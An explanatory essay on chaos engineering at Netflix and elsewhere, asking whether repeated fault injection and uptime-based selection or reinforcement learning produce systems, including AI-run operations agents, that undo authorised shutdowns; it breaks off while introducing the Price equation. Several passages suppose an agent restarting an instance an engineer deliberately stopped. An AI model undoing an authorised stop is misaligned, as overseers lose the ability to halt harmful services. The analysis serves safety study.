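# Chaos engineering and whether it breeds resistance to shutdown

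## Services built from replaceable parts, and the two reasons a part stops

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing failures in a running computer system to test whether it keeps working. It became widely known through the video-streaming company Netflix, whose program Chaos Monkey switches off the company's own servers at random. Engineers who know that any server may be shut down on any working day build services that can keep running without it.

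Engineers at Netflix explained the aim of chaos engineering in 2011 with the example of a server that fails at 3 a.m. on a Sunday without anyone noticing, because recovery software deals with it. When a server disappears, it may have crashed, or an engineer may have switched it off on purpose, say because it was sending customers' photographs to the wrong people. Common recovery software starts a replacement either way, which is what the engineers want after a crash but not after a deliberate stop. The question is whether the practice that makes services good at surviving crashes also makes them good at surviving deliberate shutdowns, particularly when AI systems run the services and have learned to do so under repeated failures. No experiment appears to test that directly, so an answer has to combine measurements of related things with derivation and some analogy.

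### A service of five instances

Suppose a company runs a website where people store photographs, and one of its programs shrinks each picture for display on phones. An instance is one running copy of such a program, or of a virtual machine (a simulated computer, several of which can share one physical machine). The company runs five instances that all do the same work. Together they provide a service, a function that a group of instances carries out for users or other programs. A program called the load balancer passes each request to one of the five, and the user who uploaded the picture doesn't know which.

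If a service needs four instances to carry the load at its busiest hour, a fifth is redundancy, or spare capacity against a failure. Suppose, as an invented example, that each instance is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. A group of four has all its instances working with probability 0.99⁴, about 96.1%, so it falls short 3.9% of the time. A group of five has at least four working with probability 0.99⁵ + 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, about 99.9%. The spare instance makes a shortfall about forty times less likely. The weakest assumption here is independence, because five instances on one physical machine all go down with it. Netflix therefore lists redundancy at several scales, from the single machine and the rack up to the data centre and the region.

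Spare capacity runs out, though, unless something finds the lost instances and replaces them. Health checks, small tests that software repeats on every instance, find them. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, offers several kinds. Under the default settings in Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, a supervising program on each machine can send an instance a web request every ten seconds and count a failure if no good answer arrives within one second. Three failures in a row trigger a restart, so a frozen instance begins restarting after roughly half a minute. A separate check determines only whether an instance should receive requests, and an instance that fails it keeps running without traffic.

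A health check covers only what its author chose to test. The default check in one product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's business of renting out computers, covers the virtual machine but not the program on it, according to AWS's *Auto Scaling health check setting*. A machine can therefore pass even if its program has crashed. The result of a check also shows only whether an instance answered, without giving a reason.

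Replacement also requires a record of what should be running, called the desired state. In this example, the desired state is five instances of the current version of the picture-shrinking program. AWS calls the number in this record the desired capacity, and changing it changes the size of the group. In Kubernetes, the record is a short text file that contains the number and a template for new instances.

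A control loop is a program that repeatedly compares what is running with the desired state and corrects the difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* uses the standard comparison with a thermostat, which measures the room and turns the heating on or off to reach the temperature a person has set. For the picture service, the loop reads five in the record, counts four running, starts one instance from the template and counts again. The loop also removes surplus instances. In an example in Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, a user starts two extra instances that carry the group's label, and the loop shuts them down at once because the group is over its number. A replacement is a new instance with a new name, so the loop maintains the count of five without preserving any particular instance.

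With all this in place the service has fault tolerance, the ability to keep working when some of its components fail.

### A crash and an order

An accidental termination occurs when a fault, or an injected event that imitates one, stops a component. An authorised stop is an order to stop from someone entitled to give it, and it should hold until someone with authority reverses it.

The 3 a.m. server might stop because a memory chip fails. Nobody chose that loss or wants it to last, so the server should be replaced quickly. It might also stop because the engineer on duty saw the misdirected photographs and shut the instance down. She is entitled to do so and wants it to stay down until someone has found the fault, so the right response is to leave it alone. A replacement might even repeat the harm. AWS's *Health checks for instances in an Auto Scaling group* explains that AWS builds each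 new instance from the group's current settings and launch template. A fault in the template would therefore come back with the new instance.

In both versions, the control loop detects four instances where the record has five. AWS counts manual termination by a user as one of the unexpected ways for an instance to end, and starts a replacement as it would after any other. Kubernetes replaces instances that end "for any reason". Information about who ended an instance often exists, but it is stored elsewhere. AWS tells customers to look for it in an audit log of past commands, which a person searches afterwards, and the replacement starts without that information.

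This distinction differs from the one between deliberate and undeliberate losses. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* divides the ways an instance can disappear into voluntary and involuntary ones, and it lists deletion by mistake under both. An administrator's mistaken deletion of a virtual machine counts as involuntary, while an owner's accidental deletion of a single instance counts as voluntary. The voluntary list also includes emptying a machine before a repair, when the operator is happy for replacements to start elsewhere. Chaos Monkey's terminations are deliberate, but they are accidental in the sense just defined because they imitate a fault and the engineers want the service to recover. Netflix also described a sister tool, Security Monkey, that terminates instances with security flaws, and an identical replacement would defeat its purpose.

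Whether to replace a lost instance depends on how long the person who caused the loss wants it to last, and whether that person has the authority to decide. An intruder who switches off an instance acts deliberately and wants the loss to be permanent, but the right response is still to replace it, because the intruder has no such authority.

### Three things that can stop

Whether chaos engineering breeds resistance to shutdown depends on what is being shut down, which may be one component, a whole service or the activity of an AI agent.

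A single instance is a component. Ending it is routine, and users of a fault-tolerant service will hardly notice.

To close the picture service for good, the company needs a different command. If an administrator deletes the five instances one by one, Kubernetes replaces them. Deleting the group's record removes all five, provided that no higher control loop manages the group, because Kubernetes by default removes the instances that belonged to a deleted group. Another option deletes the record but leaves the instances running, with nothing to replace them if they stop. A service that survives any number of instance terminations can therefore still be shut down with one correct command, so its ability to replace instances is not, by itself, evidence that the service is hard to stop.

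An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses steps towards a task and carries them out with tools, such as a command line. Its activity can be spread across more than one instance. AWS sells an agent for operations work, and its *What's new* page lists several examples among the product changes for summer and autumn 2026. Customers can have their own agents start on a schedule or when an outside event arrives. An agent that nears the limit of the text it can process hands the work to a subagent with the same tools. A message to a finished investigation resumes it with all its earlier context. If an operator ends the process running such an agent, the work may continue in a subagent or start again at the next scheduled time, and commands the agent has already issued stay in effect. To end the activity, the operator has to find the schedule and the subagents as well as the process.

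### Resistance without a wish to survive

Shutdown resistance is behaviour of a system that prevents, delays or undoes an authorised stop, whatever its cause and whether or not anything in the system aims at it. When the engineer stops the instance that is leaking photographs and the control loop starts another, the loop has undone an authorised stop. By this definition the service has shown shutdown resistance, even though no part of it aims to survive. The stopped instance is not restarted, and the loop would remove the new one if someone lowered the number in the record to four.

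"Resistance to shutdown" here covers both a replacement rule and an agent that works out that it cannot finish its task once it is off, and acts on that conclusion. People who worry about AI systems resisting shutdown usually have only the agent in mind. We use one term because the engineer has the same problem in both cases. Photographs are still going astray, and at first she may be unable to tell which cause is responsible. She can correct a replacement rule by changing a setting, whereas an agent that has learned to keep itself running may need retraining or removal, so a report that a system resists shutdown is of limited use until it names the cause.

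The definition also covers arrangements that engineers make on purpose. Kubernetes lets the owner of a five-instance service require that four be available at all times. If an administrator then asks to clear two instances off a machine that is being taken out of use, Kubernetes removes one immediately and delays removing the other. The delay is usually sensible, and the administrator can avoid it by deleting the instances directly.

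### Reinforcement learning and selection

Shutdown resistance can also arise without anyone writing it into the software. One way is through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the results of an agent's actions and training makes the actions that lead to high scores more likely. Suppose an agent looks after the picture service and earns one point for every minute with five working instances. It earns points at the same rate whether it restarts an instance that crashed or one that the engineer has just shut down, because the score depends only on how many instances are working. This reward gives the agent no reason to leave the instance off, but whether agents trained on it do learn to override people is an empirical question. Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, a press release of November 2026, describes an operations model trained with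 reinforcement learning alone, but that model's task is to find the causes of alerts, so the example of points for uptime does not describe it.

The other way is selection, in which the mix of variants changes because some survive or are kept more often than others. Suppose a company has many small services, half of which restart lost instances automatically. Each month it terminates instances at random, reviews the results, and keeps 90% of the services that restart by themselves and 30% of the rest. The self-restarting kind makes up 75% of what remains after one month (0.45 out of 0.60) and 90% after two, though no surviving service has learned anything or changed. Selection can act only on differences that the test reveals, and a test consisting only of crashes does not distinguish a service that would stay stopped on an engineer's order from one that would restart.

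### What "AI-run" means

An AI-run service is one that software agents deploy, monitor and repair with little human approval. Microsoft sells such an agent for its Azure cloud. In Microsoft's example, the agent receives an alert about high memory use and finds that memory has climbed to 94% over two hours. It finds no recent code release, but it does find a record of an earlier incident in which a restart helped. It proposes a restart, carries it out once a person approves, and checks that memory use has fallen, to 42%. The agent may add capacity instead if the evidence differs, whereas a fixed script would take the same action at every such alert. Microsoft blocks the agent from running delete commands.

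How much human approval an agent needs depends largely on a setting. Microsoft offers a Review mode, in which the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits for approval, and an Autonomous mode, in which it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in production, meaning the systems that real users depend on, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous. AWS's agent has actions that create or modify resources turned off by default. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that diagnosed a 2:33 a.m. alarm in under fourteen minutes but left the decision to the engineer on call, so that service is not AI-run in the sense meant here. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, describing a customer whose agent often fixes medium-severity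 problems before it pages an engineer, though this account comes from the company that makes the agent.

The control loop running at 3 a.m. only compares two numbers, so it has no way to detect that an engineer shut the instance down. A more independent agent in its place, if it had access to the audit log, could find the engineer's name beside the command and leave the instance off. It could also restart the instance even after finding the name, and if its training had rewarded only the number of working instances, it would have had no incentive to do otherwise.

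## How Chaos Monkey and its successors terminate parts of a live service

Amazon and Google rehearse for failures in scheduled exercises called GameDays, a forerunner of chaos engineering. Staff cause or imitate a failure by hand, see what breaks and practise their response. Causing a failure on purpose to see how a system responds is called fault injection. Tseitlin (2013), then director of cloud solutions at Netflix, explains in *The Antifragile Organization* why the company wanted failures every week or even every day instead of every quarter, often enough that a real one would go unnoticed among them. This required automation, and Chaos Monkey was the first program Netflix wrote for the purpose.

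### The daily draw

In the version Tseitlin describes, Chaos Monkey ran once an hour. It read a registry of all the services running at Netflix and applied each service's settings, which let the owners change the probability of a termination or opt out. It then picked instances at random and terminated them through the interface AWS customers use to manage their machines.

Netflix published a new version of Chaos Monkey in 2016. According to InfoQ's *Chaos Monkey 2.0 Runs via Spinnaker* (2016), the new version gets information about services from Spinnaker, Netflix's open-source system for releasing software, so it can terminate instances on Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as AWS.

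Netflix's *Enabled group* describes a weighted coin toss that Chaos Monkey makes every weekday for each group of instances to decide whether to terminate one. If so, it picks an instance at random and schedules the termination for a random time between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. that day, when engineers are there to fix whatever breaks. The owners choose the average number of working days between terminations, μ, and the program uses 1/μ as the daily probability, so an average of five days gives a probability of 1/5. The default in Netflix's *Configuring behavior via Spinnaker* is an average of two days, with a minimum of one day, so a group never loses more than one instance a day to Chaos Monkey.

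Owners also decide what counts as a group. If they treat a whole application as one group, it loses at most one instance a day, but if they divide it into three, it may lose three. Chaos Monkey normally treats each geographical region separately, but owners of a database with copies in several regions can change this so the program doesn't terminate instances of the same group in two regions at once.

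Chaos Monkey selects targets only from groups that Spinnaker lists as enabled. This is sensible, since there is little point in testing the recovery of a disabled group. But it means that years of Chaos Monkey terminations provide no evidence on whether groups that people disable stay disabled.

Owners can ask for an email after each termination, but Tseitlin reports that most don't, because terminations are common and do no noticeable harm. Netflix also has Chaos Monkey report each termination to a central record of changes, where anyone can look it up. Even so, when an engineer shuts down a faulty instance on a weekday morning, her colleagues may overlook it because they have learned to ignore terminations, and they may also fail to notice when a replacement appears.

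### How long a flaw can stay hidden

One purpose of Chaos Monkey is to make sure that a service doesn't depend on data stored on a single instance. Suppose the picture-shrinking service now has ten instances, and one of them holds the only list of pictures waiting to be shrunk. If that instance stops, the list is lost, but nobody has noticed this risk yet.

With an average of five working days between terminations, the group loses an instance with probability 1/5 on any working day. A tenth of those terminations hit the instance with the list, so the daily probability of exposing the flaw is 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.02. The average wait is therefore 1/0.02 = 50 working days, or ten weeks. The probability that such a flaw is still hidden after 100 working days, or twenty weeks, of testing is 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 0.13.

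The same arithmetic gives very different answers for other flaws and settings.

| Flaw | Average days between terminations | Chance of exposure per working day | Average wait in working days | Chance still hidden after 100 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears when one particular instance of ten stops | 5 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.13 |
| Appears when one particular instance of ten stops | 2 (default) | 0.05 | 20 | 0.006 |
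| Appears when any instance stops | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | about 2 in 10 billion |
| Appears when one particular instance stops during one busy hour of the six | 5 | 0.0033 | 300 | 0.72 |
| Appears when any instance stops at night | 5 | 0 | no end | 1 |

These figures assume that the draws on different days are independent, that all ten instances are equally likely to be terminated, and that the group stays the same size. The list may move between instances, as long as exactly one holds it at a time. The most doubtful assumption is that someone notices the damage when the instance stops, because the loss of a few waiting pictures may not change any number that engineers watch. Raising the minimum gap between terminations to three days would increase the average gap from five days to seven and the average wait from 50 days to 70. Netflix knows that long minimum gaps have this effect but doesn't correct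 for it, because the extra mathematics isn't worth the trouble.

Chaos Monkey therefore quickly finds a general inability to cope with lost instances, but takes longer to find a problem that such losses rarely trigger. It can't find some flaws at all. It runs only between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays, so Netflix has to assume that the service would respond the same way to a server failing at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. It also terminates at most one instance a day from a group, so it doesn't test what happens when two instances in that group stop in the same minute.

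### Stages of introduction and the rule for halting

Netflix introduced these tools gradually. According to Tseitlin, engineers first ran a new tool in a test environment and watched what users would experience, changing the code and trying again until they saw no ill effects. They then ran the tool on the live system, but only against services that had opted in, and added more services over several months. Once many had joined, every service became a target unless it opted out. Netflix reviewed the list of exceptions from time to time and encouraged owners to take their services off it.

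The opt-out list complicates any comparison between services Chaos Monkey tests and services it doesn't. Owners have most reason to opt out when they expect a termination to do damage, so if the tested services are more reliable, part of the difference may have existed before the first test.

Tseitlin also says that when a fault is already affecting customers, engineers must stop any automation that causes further failures, because terminating more instances would weaken the system further. This rule depends on monitoring good enough to detect the incident. It also means that Netflix needed a dependable way to stop its failure-causing software, even during a test.

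### The Simian Army sorted by purpose

Chaos Monkey soon became one of several tools that Netflix called the Simian Army. When Netflix described them in 2011, it had built some and only hoped to build many of the others. Some of these tools imitate accidents, and others remove things that someone has decided should go.

| Tool | What it does | Reason for the loss | What engineers want next |
|---|---|---|---|
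| Chaos Monkey | Terminates random instances | Imitated accident | A replacement |
| Latency Monkey | Delays replies between services | Imitated accident | Other services cope with the delay |
| Chaos Gorilla | Cuts off or terminates all instances in one data centre | Imitated accident | Other data centres take the load |
| Conformity Monkey | Shuts down instances that break Netflix's own rules | Judgement | A corrected version |
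| Security Monkey | Terminates instances with security flaws | Judgement | A corrected version |
| Doctor Monkey | Withdraws unhealthy instances and later terminates them | Judgement | A healthy replacement |
| Janitor Monkey | Disposes of unused resources | Judgement | Nothing |

A service that replaces everything it loses does well against Chaos Monkey, but it would also undo the work of Janitor Monkey and can undo that of Security Monkey. Whether chaos engineering makes services hard to shut down therefore depends on which kinds of loss they are tested against. The 2011 description of Netflix's tools includes tests of whether services recover from simulated accidents, but no test of whether something that Security Monkey or Janitor Monkey removed stays gone.

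Doctor Monkey takes an unhealthy instance out of service and gives its owners time to find the cause before terminating it. The owners still need a healthy instance to do the work, so a decision to remove an instance doesn't always mean that a replacement is unwelcome. Gremlin's *Chaos Monkey*, a guide by a company that sells a rival tool, notes that Spinnaker now does much of Doctor Monkey's work by terminating instances that fail certain checks and replacing them immediately.

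Conformity Monkey shut down instances that broke Netflix's rules. Netflix's example was an instance outside any auto-scaling group, AWS's term for a group whose size software maintains. If an engineer terminates such an instance, it stays down, because no control loop is responsible for it. Netflix considered these instances likely to cause trouble and shut them down so that their owners would relaunch them properly. The tool carried out people's decisions, but it also reduced the number of instances that would stay off after a single termination.

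Latency Monkey and Chaos Gorilla imitated failures larger than the loss of one instance. Latency Monkey could make a running service seem dead to the services that used it by adding a very long delay. This helped test whether a new service could cope with losing services it relied on, but Gremlin says the delays sometimes had unintended effects on other applications. Chaos Gorilla could imitate the loss of a data centre either by terminating every instance there or by cutting the data centre's outside connections while the instances kept running. In 2013 Netflix still ran it by hand because engineers had not finished the control system needed to spread the load over the remaining data centres.

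### From random terminations to experiments

A random termination may reveal a weakness, but if nothing visible happens, it is hard to tell what anyone has learned, because users may have had slightly more trouble than usual without anyone noticing. A chaos experiment combines a fault injection with a stated hypothesis about what will stay normal and a comparison that can refute it. O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering* distinguishes experiments from tests of already known properties because experiments produce new knowledge.

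*Chaos Engineering* (2017), by Basiri, Behnam and colleagues at Netflix, starts from a system's steady state, meaning its measurable normal behaviour. Netflix's main measure is the number of users who start streaming a video each second. It rises and falls predictably over the day, and Netflix's engineers look at it so often that they can usually tell an ordinary fluctuation from a problem. An online shop might count completed purchases instead. Measures such as processor load don't serve this purpose, because a service can be under strain internally while its users see nothing wrong. Engineers still watch these measures and may end an experiment early if they look bad.

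The hypothesis is that the steady state will continue in two groups, one that experiences the fault and a control group that doesn't. A difference between the groups counts against the hypothesis. The control group matters because the number of video starts changes for many reasons, including the time of day. Chaos Monkey's ordinary terminations have no control group.

Basiri and colleagues recommend injecting events that could really happen, such as slow connections and malformed requests as well as crashes. They recommend experimenting on the live system because a test copy never matches it completely. In one of their examples, a service returns a temporary error and a cache, which keeps recent answers for reuse, wrongly stores it. Other parts of the system receive the stored error after the original fault has gone. The problem appears only when the programs work together, so each may pass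 its own tests. Basiri and colleagues also recommend automating and repeating the experiments, since Netflix changes its software and settings hundreds of times a day and results soon go out of date.

The largest of these exercises is Chaos Kong, which imitates the loss of an entire AWS region. When Basiri and colleagues wrote, Netflix ran its services in three regions (Virginia, Oregon and Ireland) and held the exercise once a month. The hypothesis was that moving users from one region to the others would hardly affect the number of video starts. Netflix could not switch a region off, so it redirected users' requests and acted as if the region had failed. The exercise therefore tests whether users can do without a region, but it provides no evidence on how easily Netflix could shut down everything it runs there.

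The steady state can also fail to show that a shutdown has been undone. If the owners of the picture service measure the number of pictures shrunk per second, that number returns to normal once a control loop has replaced the instance that leaked photographs, and the service appears to have passed. The method would also let engineers hypothesise instead that the service will drop to four instances and stay there. But Basiri and colleagues chose their measure to track availability, which an authorised stop is supposed to reduce.

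### Netflix's automated platform

Netflix later built the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) to run such experiments with little manual work. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the platform, which one to four engineers built over about three years. The paper's example is the bookmarks service, which records where a user stopped watching. If it fails, users should still be able to watch videos, even if they have to find their place again.

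In the example, requests reach the bookmarks service through another service that runs on 180 servers. ChAP starts two copies of this other service, each on two servers. It randomly assigns 1% of users to an experimental group and another 1% to a control group, and directs each group to its own copy. Calls to bookmarks from the experimental group return errors, but the bookmarks service keeps running for everyone else, so the experiment imitates the failure of a whole service without stopping it. ChAP counts successful and failed video starts in both groups every second, and a statistical program compares the groups after the experiment.

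ChAP then tells Spinnaker to remove both copies, so shutting down whole groups of servers is a routine step for Netflix's software.

To protect customers, ChAP runs experiments only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, and concurrent experiments may together affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. ChAP ends an experiment early if it detects too much harm to users. It also blocks experiments while engineers are moving users away from a region in trouble, which builds Tseitlin's rule about real incidents into the software.

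Few teams used ChAP regularly when they had to design their own experiments. The engineers therefore added Monocle, which creates experiments from information it collects about the calls between services. It ranks them by a score that is higher for calls that more requests depend on and for calls that the software retries more often. If a call has no fallback (a sensible default to use when the call fails), a failure experiment on it gets a negative score, and Monocle doesn't run experiments with negative scores. This spares customers a predictable outage, but the automatic experiments then mostly test failures that Netflix has some reason to expect its services to survive. A high pass rate would therefore be weak evidence that the services can survive other failures.

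Monocle's experiments revealed several cases where engineers had set the wrong time limits for calls, and some where a service mattered more to the business than its owner had thought. In one experiment, ChAP delayed a call by about 900 milliseconds. The time limit was so long that all the threads (workers inside a program) available for such calls were soon waiting, and the program gave every new request its fallback answer for a while. The remedy was a shorter time limit. Basiri and colleagues report no figures for outages before and after ChAP, so these findings show that the platform can uncover real faults but not how many outages it prevented.

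ChAP also missed some failures. In one experiment it made a service appear to return errors, and the rest of the system handled them. Later, in a real incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, a failure ChAP had not simulated. ChAP can also miss a fault that affects only one brand of television, because too few people own that brand for the fault to change the total number of video starts.

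Engineers found some problems before running any experiment, such as inconsistent time limits that they spotted when Monocle put the settings of different services side by side. After an experiment, an engineer still had to check each apparent weakness, because false alarms would have damaged other teams' trust in the platform. Hochstein (2018), an engineer who worked on ChAP, adds in his talk *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix* that safety features make the system more complex. His slides include an error from Netflix's own fault-injection code, and such an error is dangerous when every application contains that code.

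### The reboot of September 2014

The best-known evidence from a real event comes from late September 2014, when AWS restarted about a tenth of its servers to fix a security flaw in its virtual machine software. InfoQ's *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* (2014) reports that the restart affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 Cassandra nodes, or database servers, which are harder to restart safely than servers that only stream video. Of those 218, 22 didn't come back. Netflix's automation detected and replaced all 22 with little human help, and the company reported no downtime that weekend.

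Netflix gave its drills much of the credit. Netflix's *A state of Xen* (2014) recounts that database failures had needed a lot of manual work. In 2013 the company automated the replacement of failed database nodes, then let Chaos Monkey terminate working ones. Over the following months, the automation improved and raised fewer false alarms. Bruce Wong, who managed chaos engineering at Netflix, told InfoQ that the biggest obstacle to including the databases in the drills had been psychological.

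It is hard to tell how much the drills helped. Netflix kept three copies of all its data, and Wong said the system could work after losing up to two thirds of its nodes. The 22 that failed to return were less than 1% of the total, so the spare copies alone might have prevented an outage. The database team was also on high alert and had rebooted one node in advance as a test. Netflix had used Chaos Gorilla to remove a third of its machines at once, after moving users away from them, but it had never rehearsed losing a tenth one by one over several days while users were still connected. The drills may have done less to prevent an outage than to save staff from replacing 22 nodes by hand.

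AWS restarted the servers deliberately, but both it and Netflix wanted them running again. The episode is therefore good evidence that the databases could survive a mass reboot, but not of how they would have responded to an authorised stop.

A controlled comparison would take similar services, randomly assign half of them to regular terminations, and count the outages in each half over a year or more. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven earlier studies and reports on chaos engineering and describes none as having done this. One of the eleven ran 760 controlled trials, but these measured how injected delays affected software on AWS and in containers, not whether a company that injects faults all year has fewer outages. The case for chaos engineering therefore depends mostly on reports by the companies that practise it and on the specific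 flaws they found.

### Use beyond Netflix

Owotogbe and colleagues also studied how widely developers use such tools in public software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website. In the current version of their study, with data from August 2026, they searched for traces of ten popular tools, found 5,410 candidate projects, and kept 1,275 after checking them by hand. The most common tool was Toxiproxy, which disturbs network connections, with 370 projects. Chaos Mesh had 309 and Chaos Monkey had 199. Adoption grew faster after 2018, but many of the projects are small, and about half of those with available data had recorded no more than 50 code changes.

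Across these projects, the researchers counted 2,410 uses of a fault. Network faults made up 45% of them, and terminating instances, which Chaos Monkey is famous for doing at random, made up 30%. Another 23% strained resources such as memory, and fewer than 3% were faults inside the application. The counts exclude private projects, and Owotogbe and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from a file in a project whether anyone ran the experiment.

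The categories for instance termination include pausing a component, restarting it, deleting it permanently, and clearing its work before removing it. They are based on what happens to the component, and none covers an order to stop that the rest of the service should not override.

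## What repeated termination selects for

A company that terminates its own servers at random for years ends up with services that survive random termination. This resembles natural selection, and a process that keeps whatever survives might also keep whatever is hard to switch off. How far this worry applies depends on how the services came to survive. At Netflix, people saw failures, worked out the causes and changed the services.

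### How people change a service after a failure

Suppose Chaos Monkey terminates the one picture-shrinking instance that holds the list of waiting pictures. Users complain about missing pictures, and an engineer finds the cause. She moves the list to a database that all ten instances can read. The service now survives terminations better, entirely because of her change. The termination itself didn't favour one program over another, since the lost instance ran the same program as the other nine and its replacement came from the same template.

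She also cares about things that the termination didn't test. When she releases a new version, the old instances have to stop and not restart. She may need to shut down an instance that is leaking photographs, and her company pays for every instance that keeps running. She would therefore have good reasons to refuse if a colleague suggested protecting the list with a routine that restarts its instance no matter who stopped it.

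Blind selection copies the variants that survive and drops the rest, without anyone checking why they survived or what else they do.

People's foresight is limited too. An engineer can avoid only the side effects she notices, and after a year of random terminations she has dealt with many crashes but no stop orders.

### The claim that failure makes a system stronger

Tseitlin called Netflix's approach antifragile, the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that grow stronger with each shock. He distinguished this from resilience, which he used to mean only surviving a failure, and claimed that Netflix's system improves "the more times and ways it fails".

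He attributes this to working habits. After a failure, Netflix's engineers ask how they could have detected it sooner, how the system could better withstand that type of failure, and how to cause it regularly. The people who write a service also run it, so whoever wakes up at night to deal with a failure can also change the code. Netflix tries not to blame anyone for mistakes, so that people can discuss them usefully.

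People make the services stronger. If every engineer at Netflix went on holiday for a month and left Chaos Monkey running, the control loops would replace each lost instance from an unchanged template, and the services would be no stronger at the end of the month. The organisation might be antifragile, as the title of Tseitlin's article implies, but the software on its own is at best resilient.

The "more times" part of the claim also needs qualifying, because repeating the same termination preserves the system's strength without adding to it. Once the engineer has moved the list of waiting pictures, terminating the same instance again only checks whether her fix still works. That check is useful because a later change to the software might put a similar list back on a single instance. Most of the further improvement came from introducing new kinds of failure. Tseitlin's history of the tools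 fits this reading. When the loss of single instances no longer had any effect, Netflix turned to instances that still ran but worked badly, and built Latency Monkey.

A fair test of antifragility would measure whether a service copes better with failures its engineers have never rehearsed as they rehearse more of other kinds. Improvement on the rehearsed failures is almost certain, so it would show little. Tseitlin reports no figures for this test, so his claim is a manager's plausible but unmeasured judgement of his own department.

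### Frequent failure as an incentive

A second explanation is that repeated termination changes what engineers find worth doing. Basiri and colleagues say that Netflix wrote Chaos Monkey to encourage its engineers to design services that keep working when they lose an instance, and that all of its engineers now do this routinely.

The more often instances fail, the sooner an engineer benefits from making a service recover automatically. Suppose that work takes her three days, and that without it she spends half a day dealing with each lost instance. She makes up the three days after six losses. If instances fail by themselves twice a year, that takes three years, and she may reasonably put the work off. If Chaos Monkey terminates one every five working days on average, it takes about six weeks.

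The same thing can happen without Chaos Monkey. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the question-and-answer network now called Stack Exchange, describes an accidental case in Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey*. Every few days one of the company's servers in Oregon stopped answering network requests, and nobody could tell which would be next. The engineers spent months looking for the cause, replacing cables and trying different network drivers. Meanwhile they had to add a second server wherever only one did an essential job, write fallbacks and remove dependencies.

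Nobody at Stack Exchange planned the failures as a lesson, so the episode supports the view that the frequency of failure matters more than the tool that causes it. But the evidence is one founder's account of one company, with no count of outages before and after.

The incentive account implies that random terminations give an engineer no reason to make a restart routine check for stop orders, because the routine is just as useful during those terminations without the check. Her other reasons to include it are stronger the more often she needs to stop things. Routine releases remove old instances all the time, so a fault in that procedure soon becomes a nuisance. An emergency order to close a whole service may come once in several years. Because the need is so rare, engineers will postpone work on the emergency stop, just as they could easily postpone automatic recovery before Chaos Monkey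 made terminations frequent.

### A model of blind selection

Now suppose that an automated process, with no engineer involved, manages a large collection of variant designs for a service. In each round, it terminates instances at random, drops every variant that fails to recover, and copies the survivors until the collection is back to its original size. All the numbers in this example are invented.

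Half the variants contain a routine that restarts the service after any stop, including an authorised one. These variants survive a round with probability 0.9. The other half have no restart routine and survive with probability 0.5. Of 1,000 variants of each kind, about 900 and 500 remain after one round, so the odds in favour of the routine rise from 1 to 1.8. Copying the survivors in proportion doesn't change the odds, and each further round multiplies them by 1.8 again. After five rounds the odds are 1.8⁵, or about 18.9, so about 95% of variants have the routine. Even if only one variant in a thousand had it at the start, most variants would have it after twelve rounds.

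Nearly all the surviving variants would therefore undo an authorised stop, although no round included a stop order. The routine that lets them recover from a crash also makes them undo authorised stops.

The result changes if we add a stop-checking variant, which restarts after a crash but stays down after an authorised stop. If it also survives with probability 0.9, random termination favours neither it nor the always-restart variant. In a small collection, one of the two may still disappear by chance, and both are equally likely to disappear if they start in equal numbers.

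However, checking for stop orders may reduce a variant's chance of survival. The routine might have to consult a record on another machine before it restarts anything, and sometimes that machine will be unreachable. Suppose this lowers the stop-checking variant's survival to 0.88. The ratio of always-restart to stop-checking variants then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.88, about 1.023, in each round, and by a factor of about 9.5 over 100 rounds.

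If the process also sends a stop order to a random tenth of the variants in each round, which variant survives more often depends on how the process scores those that receive the order. If it discards the ones that come back up and keeps the designs of the ones that stay down, the always-restart variant's survival falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the stop-checking variant's stays at 0.88. But if it counts every service that is down at the end of the round as a failure, the stop-checking variant's survival falls to 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.792, and the always-restart variant's stays at 0.9.

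| What each round contains | Survival, always-restart | Survival, stop-checking | Ratio of always-restart to stop-checking after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random terminations, checking costs nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Random terminations, checking has a small cost | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus stop orders, with variants that ignore them discarded | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.00025 |
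| The same, plus stop orders, with every stopped service counted as a failure | 0.90 | 0.792 | 3.6 | about 356,000 |

The ratios assume equal numbers at the start. Discarding variants that ignore stop orders reverses the result once the process catches more than one in 45 of the always-restart variants per round, because the stop-checking variant then gains. The last row is the most troubling because the mistake behind it is easy to make. A company that ranks designs by the share of time they were running, and forgets to exclude time when they were under orders to stop, selects against stopping far more strongly than random crashes do.

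The small disadvantage in the second row matters only when many variants go through many rounds and are copied along the way. With monthly rounds, 100 rounds take more than eight years. With only 20 variants of each kind, a round leaves on average 18 of one and 17.6 of the other, and luck easily outweighs the difference. Without copying, only about 27 of a million always-restart variants would be left after 100 rounds. A company with a few dozen services that people maintain by hand doesn't meet these conditions, but software that generates and tests thousands of designs overnight might.

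### The general rule

The model is one case of a rule that George Price published in 1970, which biologists call the Price equation. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives its standard form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is the value of some trait in a variant. Here it is 1 if the variant has the always-restart routine and 0 if it doesn't.
- z̄ is the average of z over all variants, which here is the share that have the routine. Δz̄ is the change in that share over one round.
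- w is a variant's fitness, the number of successors it leaves in the next round. Here we can use its probability of survival, since copying the survivors multiplies every w by the same number.
- w̄ is the average fitness.
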